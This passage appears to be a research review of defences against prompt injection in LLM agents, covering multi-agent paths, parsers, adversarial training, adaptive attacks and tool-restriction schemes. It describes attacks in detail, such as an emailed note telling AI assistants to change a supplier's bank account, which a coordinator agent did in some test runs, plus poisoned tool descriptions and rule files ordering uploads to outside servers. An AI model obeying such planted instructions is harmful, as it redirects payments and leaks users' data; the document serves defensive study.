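In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) objected to a diagram that labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". An agent with no access to private data can still do damage, for instance by publishing whatever a stranger tells it to. Meta describes the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and says it should supplement least privilege, not replace it.

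### Why the rule can fail for a team

The Rule of Two applies to one agent at a time, but agents in a team pass text to each other. Alhindi uses a team of agents that pays a firm's suppliers to demonstrate the problem. One agent reads supplier email, a second checks invoices against the firm's records, a third approves payments and a fourth makes them. A coordinator talks to the user and maintains the bank's list of payees.

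Each agent obeys the Rule of Two. The email agent, for example, reads untrusted text but can't see private data or change anything. However, it reports to the invoice agent, which reports to the coordinator and writes notes in a ledger that the approval and payment agents read. Text from an email can therefore reach agents that see private data and can act.

Alhindi's check for a whole team traces these paths before the system starts. It finds the agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and those that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent in both groups can change something or send something out. Four of the five agents failed this check. The list of paths is complete because it comes from the specification that the seL4 kernel enforces, so agents have no other way to communicate.

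### The accounts-payable test

Alhindi then tested whether an attacker could use one of these paths. In the test, the attacker had taken over a supplier's mailbox and sent a genuine invoice from the usual address, claiming that the supplier had changed banks. A note in the email told any AI assistant to update the supplier's account before approving the invoice. The user asked the team to process this invoice and two honest ones. Alhindi ran the test 40 times with GPT-4o-mini.

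The note reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in 7 of them the coordinator changed the supplier's account. In one run it also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. The attacker received no money during the test, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. Splitting approval and payment between two agents did not protect the payee list, because the coordinator could change it by itself.

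Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, a small program with no language model. The parser takes the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each invoice and discards the rest of the email. In 40 more runs, the note never reached any agent and no account changed.

A difference of 7 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01 on Fisher's exact test), but the design is stronger evidence that the parser works than the count is. With the parser in place, no model reads the sentence that carried the attack, so a more persuasive sentence would do no better. The test covered only one team, one model and one malicious email, so the rate of 7 in 40 is a poor guide to how often such attacks would work elsewhere.

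The sender still supplies the four fields and can enter a false total. That is less dangerous here because the invoice agent compares each invoice with the firm's orders and receipts. The parser also discards genuine notices of a change of bank, so the firm needs another way to handle them.

### Why the parser needs fixed fields

The parser works because the team needs only four facts from each email, all too short to contain an instruction. The same approach works for checking whether a bill is overdue, since a program can extract the due date and compare it with today's. It doesn't work for summarising a customer's complaint, because the team needs the complaint itself, and any field long enough for that also has room for an instruction. For such jobs, Alhindi suggests removing either access to private data or the ability to change things from any agent exposed to the text. Alternatively,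 the developer can remove the connections through which the text spreads.

An ordinary parser needs documents with a predictable layout. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) uses a language model as the parser instead, so it can handle the results of any tool. Before the agent calls a tool, the model specifies what data the result should contain, in what format and within what limits. For example, a date might have to follow a set pattern, and an age might have to be between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits. If the agent looks up a contact to get an email address, it receives the address without the comments field, where an attacker might have hidden an instruction.

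A second step deals with free text, such as an email that the user wants summarised. The software shows the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software tells the model to delete whatever triggered the call from the text.

The researchers tested the two steps together on AgentDojo. The table gives results for the strongest of their three static attacks. Each cell lists the figures for no defence / tool filter / parsing and checking.

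| Model | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% / 65.0% / 48.5% | 26.5% / 5.7% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% / 44.3% / 28.9% | 22.2% / 5.6% / 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% / 72.2% / 45.4% | 29.8% / 7.9% / 0.1% |

The combination stopped nearly every attack, but the agents completed between 22% and 46% fewer tasks than with no defence. For Qwen3, the best of the three without a defence, most of the loss came from checking free text. It completed 63.9% of tasks with extraction alone but only 42.3% with checking alone. When checking, it often mistook ordinary text for an attack and deleted information it needed. The difference between the two steps was much smaller for the other two models.

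These results offer weaker assurance than Alhindi's parser, even though the attack success rates are close to zero. The model that extracts the data has to read the attacker's text, so an adaptive attacker could try to hijack the extraction, which Yu, Cheng and Liu did not test. They also acknowledge that their method misses within-tool hijackings. For example, if a poisoned contact record lists the attacker's email address as a doctor's, the address has the right format, so the doctor's payment goes to the attacker.

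## Does training hold against an attacker who adapts?

Most of the low attack success rates for trained models so far came from tests with static attacks. A trained model might ignore a thousand injections and obey the next one because its wording is new, whereas a parser that discards free text works however the attacker words the injection. Critics of fine-tuning argue that its developers' tests were too easy. Several groups have since rerun the tests with attackers who keep revising their injections until one works.

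### What adaptive attacks did to fine-tuned models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting the attack to each. Their success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although most had near-zero rates in their original evaluations. They gave the attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all, not how much effort breaking it would take.

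The 12 defences included StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Against StruQ, the team used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, which got the protected model to produce the attacker's phrase in every case they tried. Against Meta-SecAlign, they used an automated search that repeatedly rewrites an injection based on the results. It succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 2% for static attacks. Neither attack needs the protected model's weights.

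Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of manipulated pictures gave little protection against new ones. Training worked only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign trained on simple planted instructions, so their failure is weak evidence about what training against stronger attacks could achieve.

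Automated attacks may also understate the danger. The team ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the people collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, had already found problems with StruQ and SecAlign when the attacker has the model's weights. They scored attacks from 0 to 1, roughly the share of injected tasks that the model completed. Against StruQ, the GCG attack scored 0.80 and 0.88 on two benchmarks, and 1.00 on both once they had adapted it to the defence. Against SecAlign, it scored 0.24 and 0.72, rising to 0.46 and 0.88 after adaptation. The tests used only 50 and 25 cases respectively, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.88 amounts to four more successes.

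Jia and colleagues also found a loss of usefulness that the original tests had missed. With no attack, the Llama 3 8B model's score on the first benchmark fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. The developers had judged quality by comparing answers with those of an old OpenAI model, which a weakened model could still beat. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on its instruction hierarchy, kept its usefulness but failed against a static, hand-written attack, which scored 0.68 and 0.75.

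Attackers rarely have the weights of a commercial model, and attacks that need the weights tend to produce gibberish that a simple filter can catch. These objections apply to the GCG results but not to those of Nasr's team.

### The one check that held

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, including one with no defence. The developer's instructions to the model contained three secrets. An automated attacker sent the model ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, revising its approach based on the replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks replies containing text from the instructions.

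This supports enforcing security outside the model, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning. The researchers tested no fine-tuned defence. Their "instruction hierarchy" was only a paragraph in the prompt telling the model which text had priority. The attacker was also the user, the goal was to leak a secret, and the model had no tools to misuse.

The filter's perfect record is partly a result of the scoring. The filter and the scoring program both look for exact matches, so a secret spelled out letter by letter would get past the filter and not count as a leak. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, acknowledge this. By their count, with every defence except the filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions and none extracted a secret.

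### Training on stronger attacks

Google had tried harder training before most of these criticisms appeared. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe writing varied conversations involving different tools and private data, and using automated attackers to find injections that worked in them. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples in which it ignored the injection and finished the user's task, and added reinforcement learning.

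Three automated attackers then built new injections against Gemini 2.5 to test the result. They tried to make the model send out the user's passport number through an email tool, which had been part of the training, or a calendar tool, which had not. The attackers could query the model thousands of times and in some cases see its output probabilities. Each table cell gives the attack success rate against Gemini 2.0, then against Gemini 2.5.

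| Attack method | Email tool | Calendar tool |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Training nearly stopped Beam Search attacks, which add random-looking text, from working, but it did much less against attacks in natural language. Some of the change may not be due to the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability may have made it easier to attack in natural language.

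A set of 1,799 prompts with injections built for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with static attacks like these.

They recommend training as one layer of defence among several. Adding a warning to the trained model not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of that protection probably came from the warning, since the same warning held TAP to 10.8% on the older model, which didn't have the training. But a developer can't use such a warning when the user wants the assistant to share private information with someone.

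In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) respond more directly to Nasr's team by generating attacks during training, as the critics had recommended. An automated attacker makes up to 240 attempts at each example, and the model trains on the strong injections the attacker finds. One of the SecPO researchers, Chawin Sitawarin, had built the search attack that broke Meta-SecAlign.

SecPO also changes the loss. In DPO, the frozen copy of the original model is also given the attacked input and is easily fooled by it, so the loss levels off once the model in training is much safer than this unsafe one. SecPO replaces π₀(y | attacked input) with π₀(y | clean input), the original model's probability of producing response y with no injection.

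In the earlier prime-number example, the DPO loss had fallen to 0.04 once the right answer had a log probability of −18 and the dinosaur answer −45, so little was left to correct. Suppose the frozen copy, given the clean input, assigns the two answers log probabilities of −10 and −60. The number inside σ is now 0.1 × (−18 + 10) − 0.1 × (−45 + 60) = −2.3, and the loss is 2.4, so training keeps making the dinosaur answer less likely. In a real run on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the log probability of the attacker's answers to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

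When given 800 attempts at each AgentDojo case, the critics' own search attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases against Qwen3.6-27B with both changes, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Across three kinds of adaptive attack, the highest success rate was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Nine tests of usefulness showed no noticeable loss. Harder training therefore addresses much of the criticism, though an 8.8% chance of losing money would still be high for a bank.

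### PIPETTE: more attacks or more kinds of attack

It seems natural to train a model against the automated attacker that finds the most successful injections. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) tested this assumption with two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% of the pairs and found 4,282 working injections. PISmith succeeded on 69% and found 7,132.

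The team then trained the model separately on each collection and tested it against three new attacks, two of them adaptive. After reinforcement learning, the worst of these attacks succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the model trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies actions from runs without an attack. The table gives the worst-case attack success rate in each setting and includes results for PIPETTE's own collection.

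| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four settings, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from only 40 cases. The largest difference, 19 successes against 11, could be chance (p ≈ 0.1 on Fisher's exact test), and the other three are one or two cases each. The team also chose the 40 cases because static attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe cases known to be vulnerable, not typical tasks.

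He et al. suggest that PISmith kept reusing a few strategies. Both older attackers have rules to encourage variety, but these rules measure differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) argues that when a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers should ask how many were really different.

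PIPETTE rewards its attacker for finding new strategies:

1. When an injection works, a language model describes how it redirected the agent, leaving out details of the particular task.
2. Software converts these descriptions into lists of numbers and finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them.
3. For each later success, another language model judges how fully the known strategies explain it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bonus is 1 minus that score, and a failed injection earns none.
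4. Every 25 training steps, the software updates the list of strategies, so an idea that earned a large bonus last time earns little now.

An injection that known strategies explain with a score of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, however original its wording. By the end, PIPETTE's strategies explained unfamiliar attacks on Qwen3-4B with a score of about 0.60, compared with about 0.20 for RL-Hammer's. A model assigns these scores, and nobody has checked them against human opinion. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so a large collection does no harm if its attacks vary enough.

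### How PIPETTE trains the agent

Training on varied attacks can still produce an agent that gives up whenever it sees something suspicious. Supervised training on PIPETTE's collection cut Llama's benign utility from 40% to 30%. The full method therefore first teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether the last tool result contains an instruction and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making these checks and for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

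A further reward covers individual tokens. The software takes each token the agent wrote and calculates how likely it would have been if a note had told the agent to ignore the injection, and how likely if the note had told it to obey:

r = log π(token | attacked input, note to ignore) − log π(token | attacked input, note to obey)

If a word of the bill summary has a probability of 0.4 with the first note and 0.05 with the second, r is about 2.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the first digit of the attacker's account number has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5, r is about −6.2. The software subtracts the average r, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and multiplies it by 0.1, so this reward only adjusts the main one.

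Unlike SecOPD, PIPETTE leaves the injection in the input when it scores each token, so the agent learns to recognise the injection and still use the text around it. The agent also writes out its checks, which should give a monitoring system more evidence of an attack than SecOPD does.

In a test on Qwen3-4B with one static attack, the reward for finishing the task safely cut attack success from 46.2% to 3.6%, but benign utility fell from 61.9% to 59.8%. Adding the written checks and the token reward lowered attack success to 1.4% and raised benign utility to 65.0%.

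Five static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded an average of 0.48% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 0.43% on Llama 3.1 8B. In the adaptive tests, attackers had about 250 attempts at each of the 40 difficult cases. In the table, the first attack success rate in each cell is for TAP and the second is for a version of the search Nasr's team used. The last column compares benign utility before and after PIPETTE.

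| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% / 17.5% | Meta-SecAlign: 2.5% / 12.5% | 0% / 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% / 70.0% | SecOPD: 15.0% / 30.0% | 2.5% / 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% / 92.5% | – | 5.0% / 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, already had instruction-hierarchy training, so its 92.5% figure also supports the critics. The SecOPD figures fill a gap in that method's own evaluation, which tested agents only against static attacks.

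PIPETTE did better in every comparison and reduced utility only slightly without an attack. Under attack, though, Qwen3.6-27B completed 87.5% to 90% of the users' tasks, down from 97.5%. The results are also very uncertain, because 4 successes in 40 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers did not tailor its instructions to PIPETTE. They acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

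### How many attempts the attacker gets

Meta-SecAlign's results depend heavily on the attacker. One test comes from *CoDeL* (2026), which trains a defender alongside an evolving attacker and reports a success rate of 8.1% for its own model on AutoDojo's adaptive attacks. The tests use different base models, so the attacker explains only part of the variation.

| Tested by | Attack | Success rate against Meta-SecAlign |
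|---|---|---|
| Its developers | Static | 2% |
| He and colleagues | About 250 attempts by a small model on each difficult case | 12.5% |
| *CoDeL* | AutoDojo's adaptive attacks | 18.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 800 attempts per case | 78.8% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Search with a large computing budget | 96% |

A low success rate under an "adaptive" attack can mean that the attack was weak. On the text tasks in *SecOPD*, a basic adaptive attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 5.5% of the time, while the PISmith attack succeeded 94.0% of the time.

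Even a low success rate per attempt can add up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%. To keep the total risk to 1% over 100 attempts, the developer would need to reduce p to about 0.01%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If attacks always succeeded on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, 100 attempts at one task would be no more likely to succeed than one. The earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface fall between this case and full independence. According to VentureBeat, extra safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

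An attacker who learns can also do better than one who guesses independently each time. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, the two strongest prompt-based defences leaked little for more than 2,400 attacks, then leaked nearly everything within a single round. Both would have looked strong in a test that stopped after 250 attacks.

The victim may see only one of these attempts, because an attacker can develop an injection using their own access to the model and then send the finished text to other people. Shi's team found that developing one cost less than $10 against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. If an injection works on 1% of a bank's customers and reaches 100,000 of them, about 1,000 lose money, whether or not the cases are independent. Limiting attempts per customer would not help.

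### Whether a narrow task helps

A narrow task might make training more effective, because it leaves the attacker fewer goals and lets the developer train on the exact instruction, format and tools the model will use.

Giving a generally trained model a narrow job doesn't seem to be enough to stop an attacker who adapts. Jia's team broke StruQ and SecAlign on a benchmark of seven fixed text tasks, such as detecting spam and correcting grammar. Nasr's team also attacked a sentiment classifier guarded by a fine-tuned detector. They made it classify spam instead, with over 80% accuracy, and made a spam classifier classify sentiment. The fixed output format limited what the attacker could gain but didn't stop the attack.

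Evidence is mixed on whether training on the right tools helps. Against Gemini, TAP's success rate fell by 46 percentage points for the email tool used in training and by only 5 for the unfamiliar calendar tool. But Actor Critic's rate fell by about 38% in relative terms for both tools, and Beam Search almost stopped working on both.

Training on every known kind of attack may also help less than expected. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on three attack strategies lowered the success rate of three others from 37.2% to 26.9%. Training on all six lowered it only slightly further, to 25.5%, so about a quarter of the attacks still worked even though the model had trained on the same kinds.

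PIPETTE's protection carried over from shopping, software and everyday tasks to AgentDojo's bank, travel agency and office tasks, although the two sets of tasks shared some tools. This suggests that attackers can mislead a model in much the same ways across tasks. If so, narrowing the task reduces what an attacker can ask for without reducing the number of ways to mislead the model.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a narrow task. Researchers could do that by training one copy of a model on a single task and another on many, with the same number and variety of attacks, and then testing both against the same adaptive attacker. The tests of Jatmo's single-task models come closest, but they didn't include a broadly trained version of the same model and used weaker attackers than Nasr's team did.

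A narrow task makes thorough testing more practical. He et al. used only 40 cases because running both adaptive attacks on their full set of 420 could have taken 209,160 runs for each model. A developer whose assistant only summarises bills might need to test one user task against nine attacker goals, which makes nine cases. The same two attacks would take at most 4,482 runs, few enough to repeat whenever the model changes.

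## Can the needed tools be known in advance?

If the banking assistant can only read files while it summarises a bill, an attacker cannot make it send a payment, however many times they rewrite the injection. That is a strong reason to prefer tool restriction to training. But someone first has to decide that reading files is enough for the task, and it is safest to decide this before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written.

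Shavit assumes that the user's request already determines most of what an honest run of the agent needs. Li and colleagues, who built the AgentDyn benchmark, think this is true mainly of benchmark tasks. For example, when a user says "pay the bill", the agent can predict that it will need two tool calls, one to read the file and one to send the money. They think people increasingly give agents work that can't be planned in advance.

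### When one result decides the next tool

Debenedetti and colleagues, who tested the tool filter, write that it fails when the agent needs the result of one tool call to know what to do next. Suppose the user says "sort out this letter from the electricity company". If the letter is a bill, the assistant needs to send money. If it is a request for a meter reading, the assistant needs email, and if it is a notice that the March payment never arrived, the assistant needs the list of transactions. Before anyone opens the letter, the software can either guess which tool to allow or allow all of them, which restricts nothing.

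Even a request that looks predictable can involve an unexpected step, such as the checkout page in AgentDyn that requires a login. Li and colleagues found that the tool filter lost much of its usefulness on AgentDyn's tasks, as did CaMeL and DRIFT, two other defences that start from a plan. The agents also had an average of 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. Progent's performance dropped sharply, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate access rules for so many tools.

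Some defences, such as IPIGuard, plan the tool calls in advance but permit limited additions during the task. According to *ToolFence* (2026), IPIGuard's restrictions on new actions can still interfere with legitimate work.

Models also make mistakes when the tools are predictable. GPT-5.2's plans left out a tool in about 15% of Shavit's AgentDojo tasks. Shavit counted any tool that the undefended agent had used as needed, so some of the missing tools may not have been necessary.

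### When planted text outlasts the task

Even if the list of tools is correct for every task, the user can still be at risk over a longer session. Debenedetti's team warned that an instruction planted in a bill can do nothing while the software summarises the bill, then take effect later, when the user asks to pay the rent and the software adds the money-sending tool.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends revoking or reducing an agent's permissions when each task ends. That is sensible, but it doesn't solve this problem, because removing the tool leaves the planted sentence in place.

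The attacker's opportunities grow with the length of the session. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the agent has every tool the attack needs. If later requests followed the same pattern, the chance that at least one of the next five would supply those tools would be 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. The model would still have to obey the old instruction, so this is not an attack success rate. A tool list that works well for one task may therefore give much weaker protection over a long session. A program that only summarises bills can avoid the problem by starting a new session for each bill, since it doesn't need to remember the last one.

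### When a description misleads the choice

A model chooses a list of tools by reading the user's request and a description of each tool. Developers often install tools written by outsiders, who usually write the descriptions too.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, studied an attacker who publishes a tool that a developer then installs. The tool's description presents it as a useful companion to a genuine tool. They tested this on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. For each genuine tool, they made five attempts to place the attacker's tool before it and five to place it after. For 50 of the 66, the agent called the attacker's tool at least once. The attacker could then collect data from 48 of the genuine tools and corrupt the inputs or results of 45.

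In a test on ten of the genuine tools, AgentDojo's tool filter reduced the hijacking rate only a little, from 78% to 67% when the attacker's tool came first and from 73% to 57% when it came second. The filter sometimes removed the genuine tool as well, including a search engine the agent needed to look up share prices. When the researchers reworded the descriptions to make the malicious tools seem necessary, attacks succeeded about as often as without the filter.

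An attacker can also put instructions in the description of a tool that the agent never calls. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, point out that the model receives the available descriptions every time it plans a step. Text in the description of a currency converter could therefore cause the model to send money with the bank's own payment tool. Clearing the conversation between tasks would not help, because the software loads the descriptions again.

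The team altered the descriptions of about 40% of AgentDojo's tools, mostly ones that agents rarely use, and gave GPT-4o each of the 97 user tasks. Attacks succeeded in 42% of tasks with no defence and 10% with the tool filter, which also reduced benign utility from 78% to 69%. Their own remedy, isolated planning, works like this:

1. The model proposes a tool call. A language model then checks whether the tool fits the user's task and whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier results.
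2. If either check fails, the software refuses the call and moves the tool to a separate list. In the example, this would be the bank's payment tool, which is genuine but which the converter's description has led the model to misuse.
3. The model plans the step again, once with each list. When it considers the payment tool, it no longer sees the converter's description.
4. The software checks the new proposal in the same way before running it.

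This cut attack success from 43% to 2%, while benign utility fell from 76% to 72%. Keeping the checks but removing the separate lists left attack success at 2%, but benign utility dropped to 56%. The checks therefore seem to stop the attacks, and the lists let the agent keep working afterwards.

The separation may be weaker in practice than in the design. The planning prompt printed in the paper contains both lists, with an instruction to choose from only one. The check on arguments also accepts any account number from an earlier tool result, including one from a poisoned bill. Attacks optimised against the defence succeeded at most 2% of the time, but the team ran them on GPT-4o-mini, where they succeeded at most about 15% of the time even with no defence.

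A developer whose agent has a fixed set of tools can replace misleading tool descriptions before anyone uses the agent. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) run each tool in a controlled setting and have a model write a new description based on what the tool did. In their tests, this stopped every attack that hid instructions in a description. It also removed most of the advantage that a flattering description gave a malicious tool over five harmless ones with the same function. The developer would have to repeat the process whenever a tool changed, and a malicious tool could behave well during the controlled run.

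### A fixed plan with a reviewer

Shavit's audit also sets permissions in advance, but in more detail than a list of tools. Before the agent starts, GPT-5.2 reads the request and the tool catalogue and writes a plan, called an intent graph. Each step names the permitted tools, any limits on their arguments, and the steps that must come first. For "pay this bill", the plan might allow the assistant to read the named file and then send money. It would leave the payee open, because that information is in the bill. Ordinary code then checks every call against the plan, which takes a few millionths of a second.

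In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a summary of an event and the email addresses of the other people invited. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. An instruction planted in the event's description had made the original agent send an email to the attacker, a call that the audit would have blocked.

Shavit replayed GPT-4o's recorded runs on 76 tasks to see which calls different versions of the audit would have caught. The audit blocks a call that uses an unlisted tool or comes too early, and flags for review a call with unexpected arguments. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if it reached a harmful step, and the "flagged or blocked" column includes every task in the last column.

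| What the audit checks | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks flagged or blocked | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and order | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with the user's own data free to read | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

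The full audit cut attack success from 45.7% to 3.3% under a stricter count that includes attacks that got no further than a harmless first call. It also caused a problem in 40% of the tasks without an attack.

The order of the steps was harder to predict than the tools. On a separate set of tasks that Shavit used for development, 26 of the 35 wrongly caught calls came earlier than the plan allowed, and only 7 used a tool the plan had left out. Checking the order also prevented few additional attacks. A developer who knows which tools a task needs, but not their order, can therefore restrict only the tools while losing little security.

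Shavit adds a second model that reviews the calls the audit has caught, to rescue some of the legitimate ones. Its input is the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the call in question, but no tool results, so an attacker's text can reach it only if the agent has copied that text into an argument. With the full audit, the reviewer approved 23 of 73 legitimate calls and 1 of 238 malicious ones. The malicious call it approved was an email search that could also have been part of the user's task. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

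Keeping tool results from the reviewer protects it but also limits what it can sensibly approve. If a checkout page requires a login, the reviewer can guess that logging in is a normal part of shopping, but if a letter asks for a reply by email, the reviewer can't learn that from the request or the plan. Shavit did not test attacks designed to persuade the reviewer. The results also come from replayed runs, in which the agent had no chance to try another route after a refusal.

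### Choosing the tools at each step

AgenTRIM makes the decision later, during the task. It classes tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk, then adds three controls to the agent's loop:

1. A filter looks at the tool calls the agent has just proposed. If all of them are low-risk, the agent can use any low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it can use only the tools it proposed. If the proposal is mixed, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.
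2. A language model acts as a judge and approves or rejects each high-risk call.
3. After the step, a model summarises the progress so far from the user's request, the calls and their results. At the next step, the judge relies on this summary alone.

The agent therefore doesn't have to list its tools in advance. If the electricity company's letter turns out to need a reply, the agent can propose sending an email, and the judge decides whether that fits the task.

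Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and averaged the results of five runs. Each cell shows the success rate of a static attack, followed by benign utility.

| Setting | No defence | Tool filter | AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 13.4% / 61.5% | 1.6% / 50.5% | 0% / 76.5% |
| Travel | 6.6% / 74.0% | 4.6% / 78.0% | 0% / 73.0% |
| Banking | 36.5% / 78.7% | 11.4% / 70.0% | 0.9% / 80.0% |
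| Slack | 56.4% / 80.8% | 4.0% / 66.2% | 12.7% / 80.0% |
| All four | 24.3% / 71.1% | 4.6% / 62.8% | 2.3% / 77.1% |

Utility under attack also rose, from 60.4% with no defence to 69.2% with AgenTRIM. The summaries probably account for much of the gain, since utility fell significantly when the team removed them. Without them, the agent tended to repeat mistakes. For example, when a user asked it to update a rent payment, it repeatedly searched recent transactions before checking scheduled ones. With AgenTRIM, tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much.

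AgenTRIM was weakest on Slack, where one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent visit a particular website. AgenTRIM counts fetching a page as reading, so the judge never reviewed those calls, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Shavit's audit does check web requests.

The late decision also gives the attacker more influence. At a high-risk step, AgenTRIM's filter allows whichever tool the agent has just proposed. By then the agent has read the letter, so an injection may have caused the proposal, and only the judge can block the call. *LivePI* (2026) similarly notes that any check on tool calls comes after planted text may already have affected the model's plan and answer, so its own defence also screens the text for suspicious patterns before the model reads it.

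AgenTRIM's judge is also exposed to the attacker, though less directly. It relies on a summary that draws on tool results, so a well-written injection might appear there as part of the user's task. Betser and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, but all were static and none targeted the summary. The tool filter doesn't have this weakness, because the software makes the list of tools before the agent opens a letter containing the attacker's text.

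If a developer chooses the tools at the start, some legitimate work won't get done, but choosing them later gives an attacker a chance to influence the choice. For a narrow task, the developer has little reason to take that risk, because the list made at the start can already be right. For an open-ended request such as "sort out this letter", choosing later may be the only way to finish the job without allowing every tool. A developer can also split the decision by fixing the tools that send or change things at the start and choosing the reading tools later, since a mistake with reading tools usually does little harm.

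### Testing whether a task is narrow

A developer may not know in advance whether a task is narrow. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a test for coding agents that a developer could adapt to find out. Coding agents often read rule files, which explain a project's conventions, and an attacker can add harmful instructions to these files. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to rename a function, and the rule file also tells it to upload an archive to an outside server. Aletheia handles this in four steps:

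1. A language model turns the file's requests into a list of permissions. The upload needs three: to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that enforces the permissions. It has all three, along with the basic access that renaming requires. Ordinary software tests then check the renamed function.
3. The software restores the original project, removes one permission and runs the agent again with the same task and the same rule file. It does this separately for each permission, so three permissions take four runs.
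4. If the result passes the tests both with and without a permission, the task didn't need it, and the software reports the rule file as suspicious. It first confirms that the removal had an effect, since another permission might cover the same file or server.

With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the method caught all 314 rule files that contained attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. The perfect detection rate was easier to achieve because the researchers used the same small renaming task for every file, and an attack is unlikely to involve anything that such a task needs.

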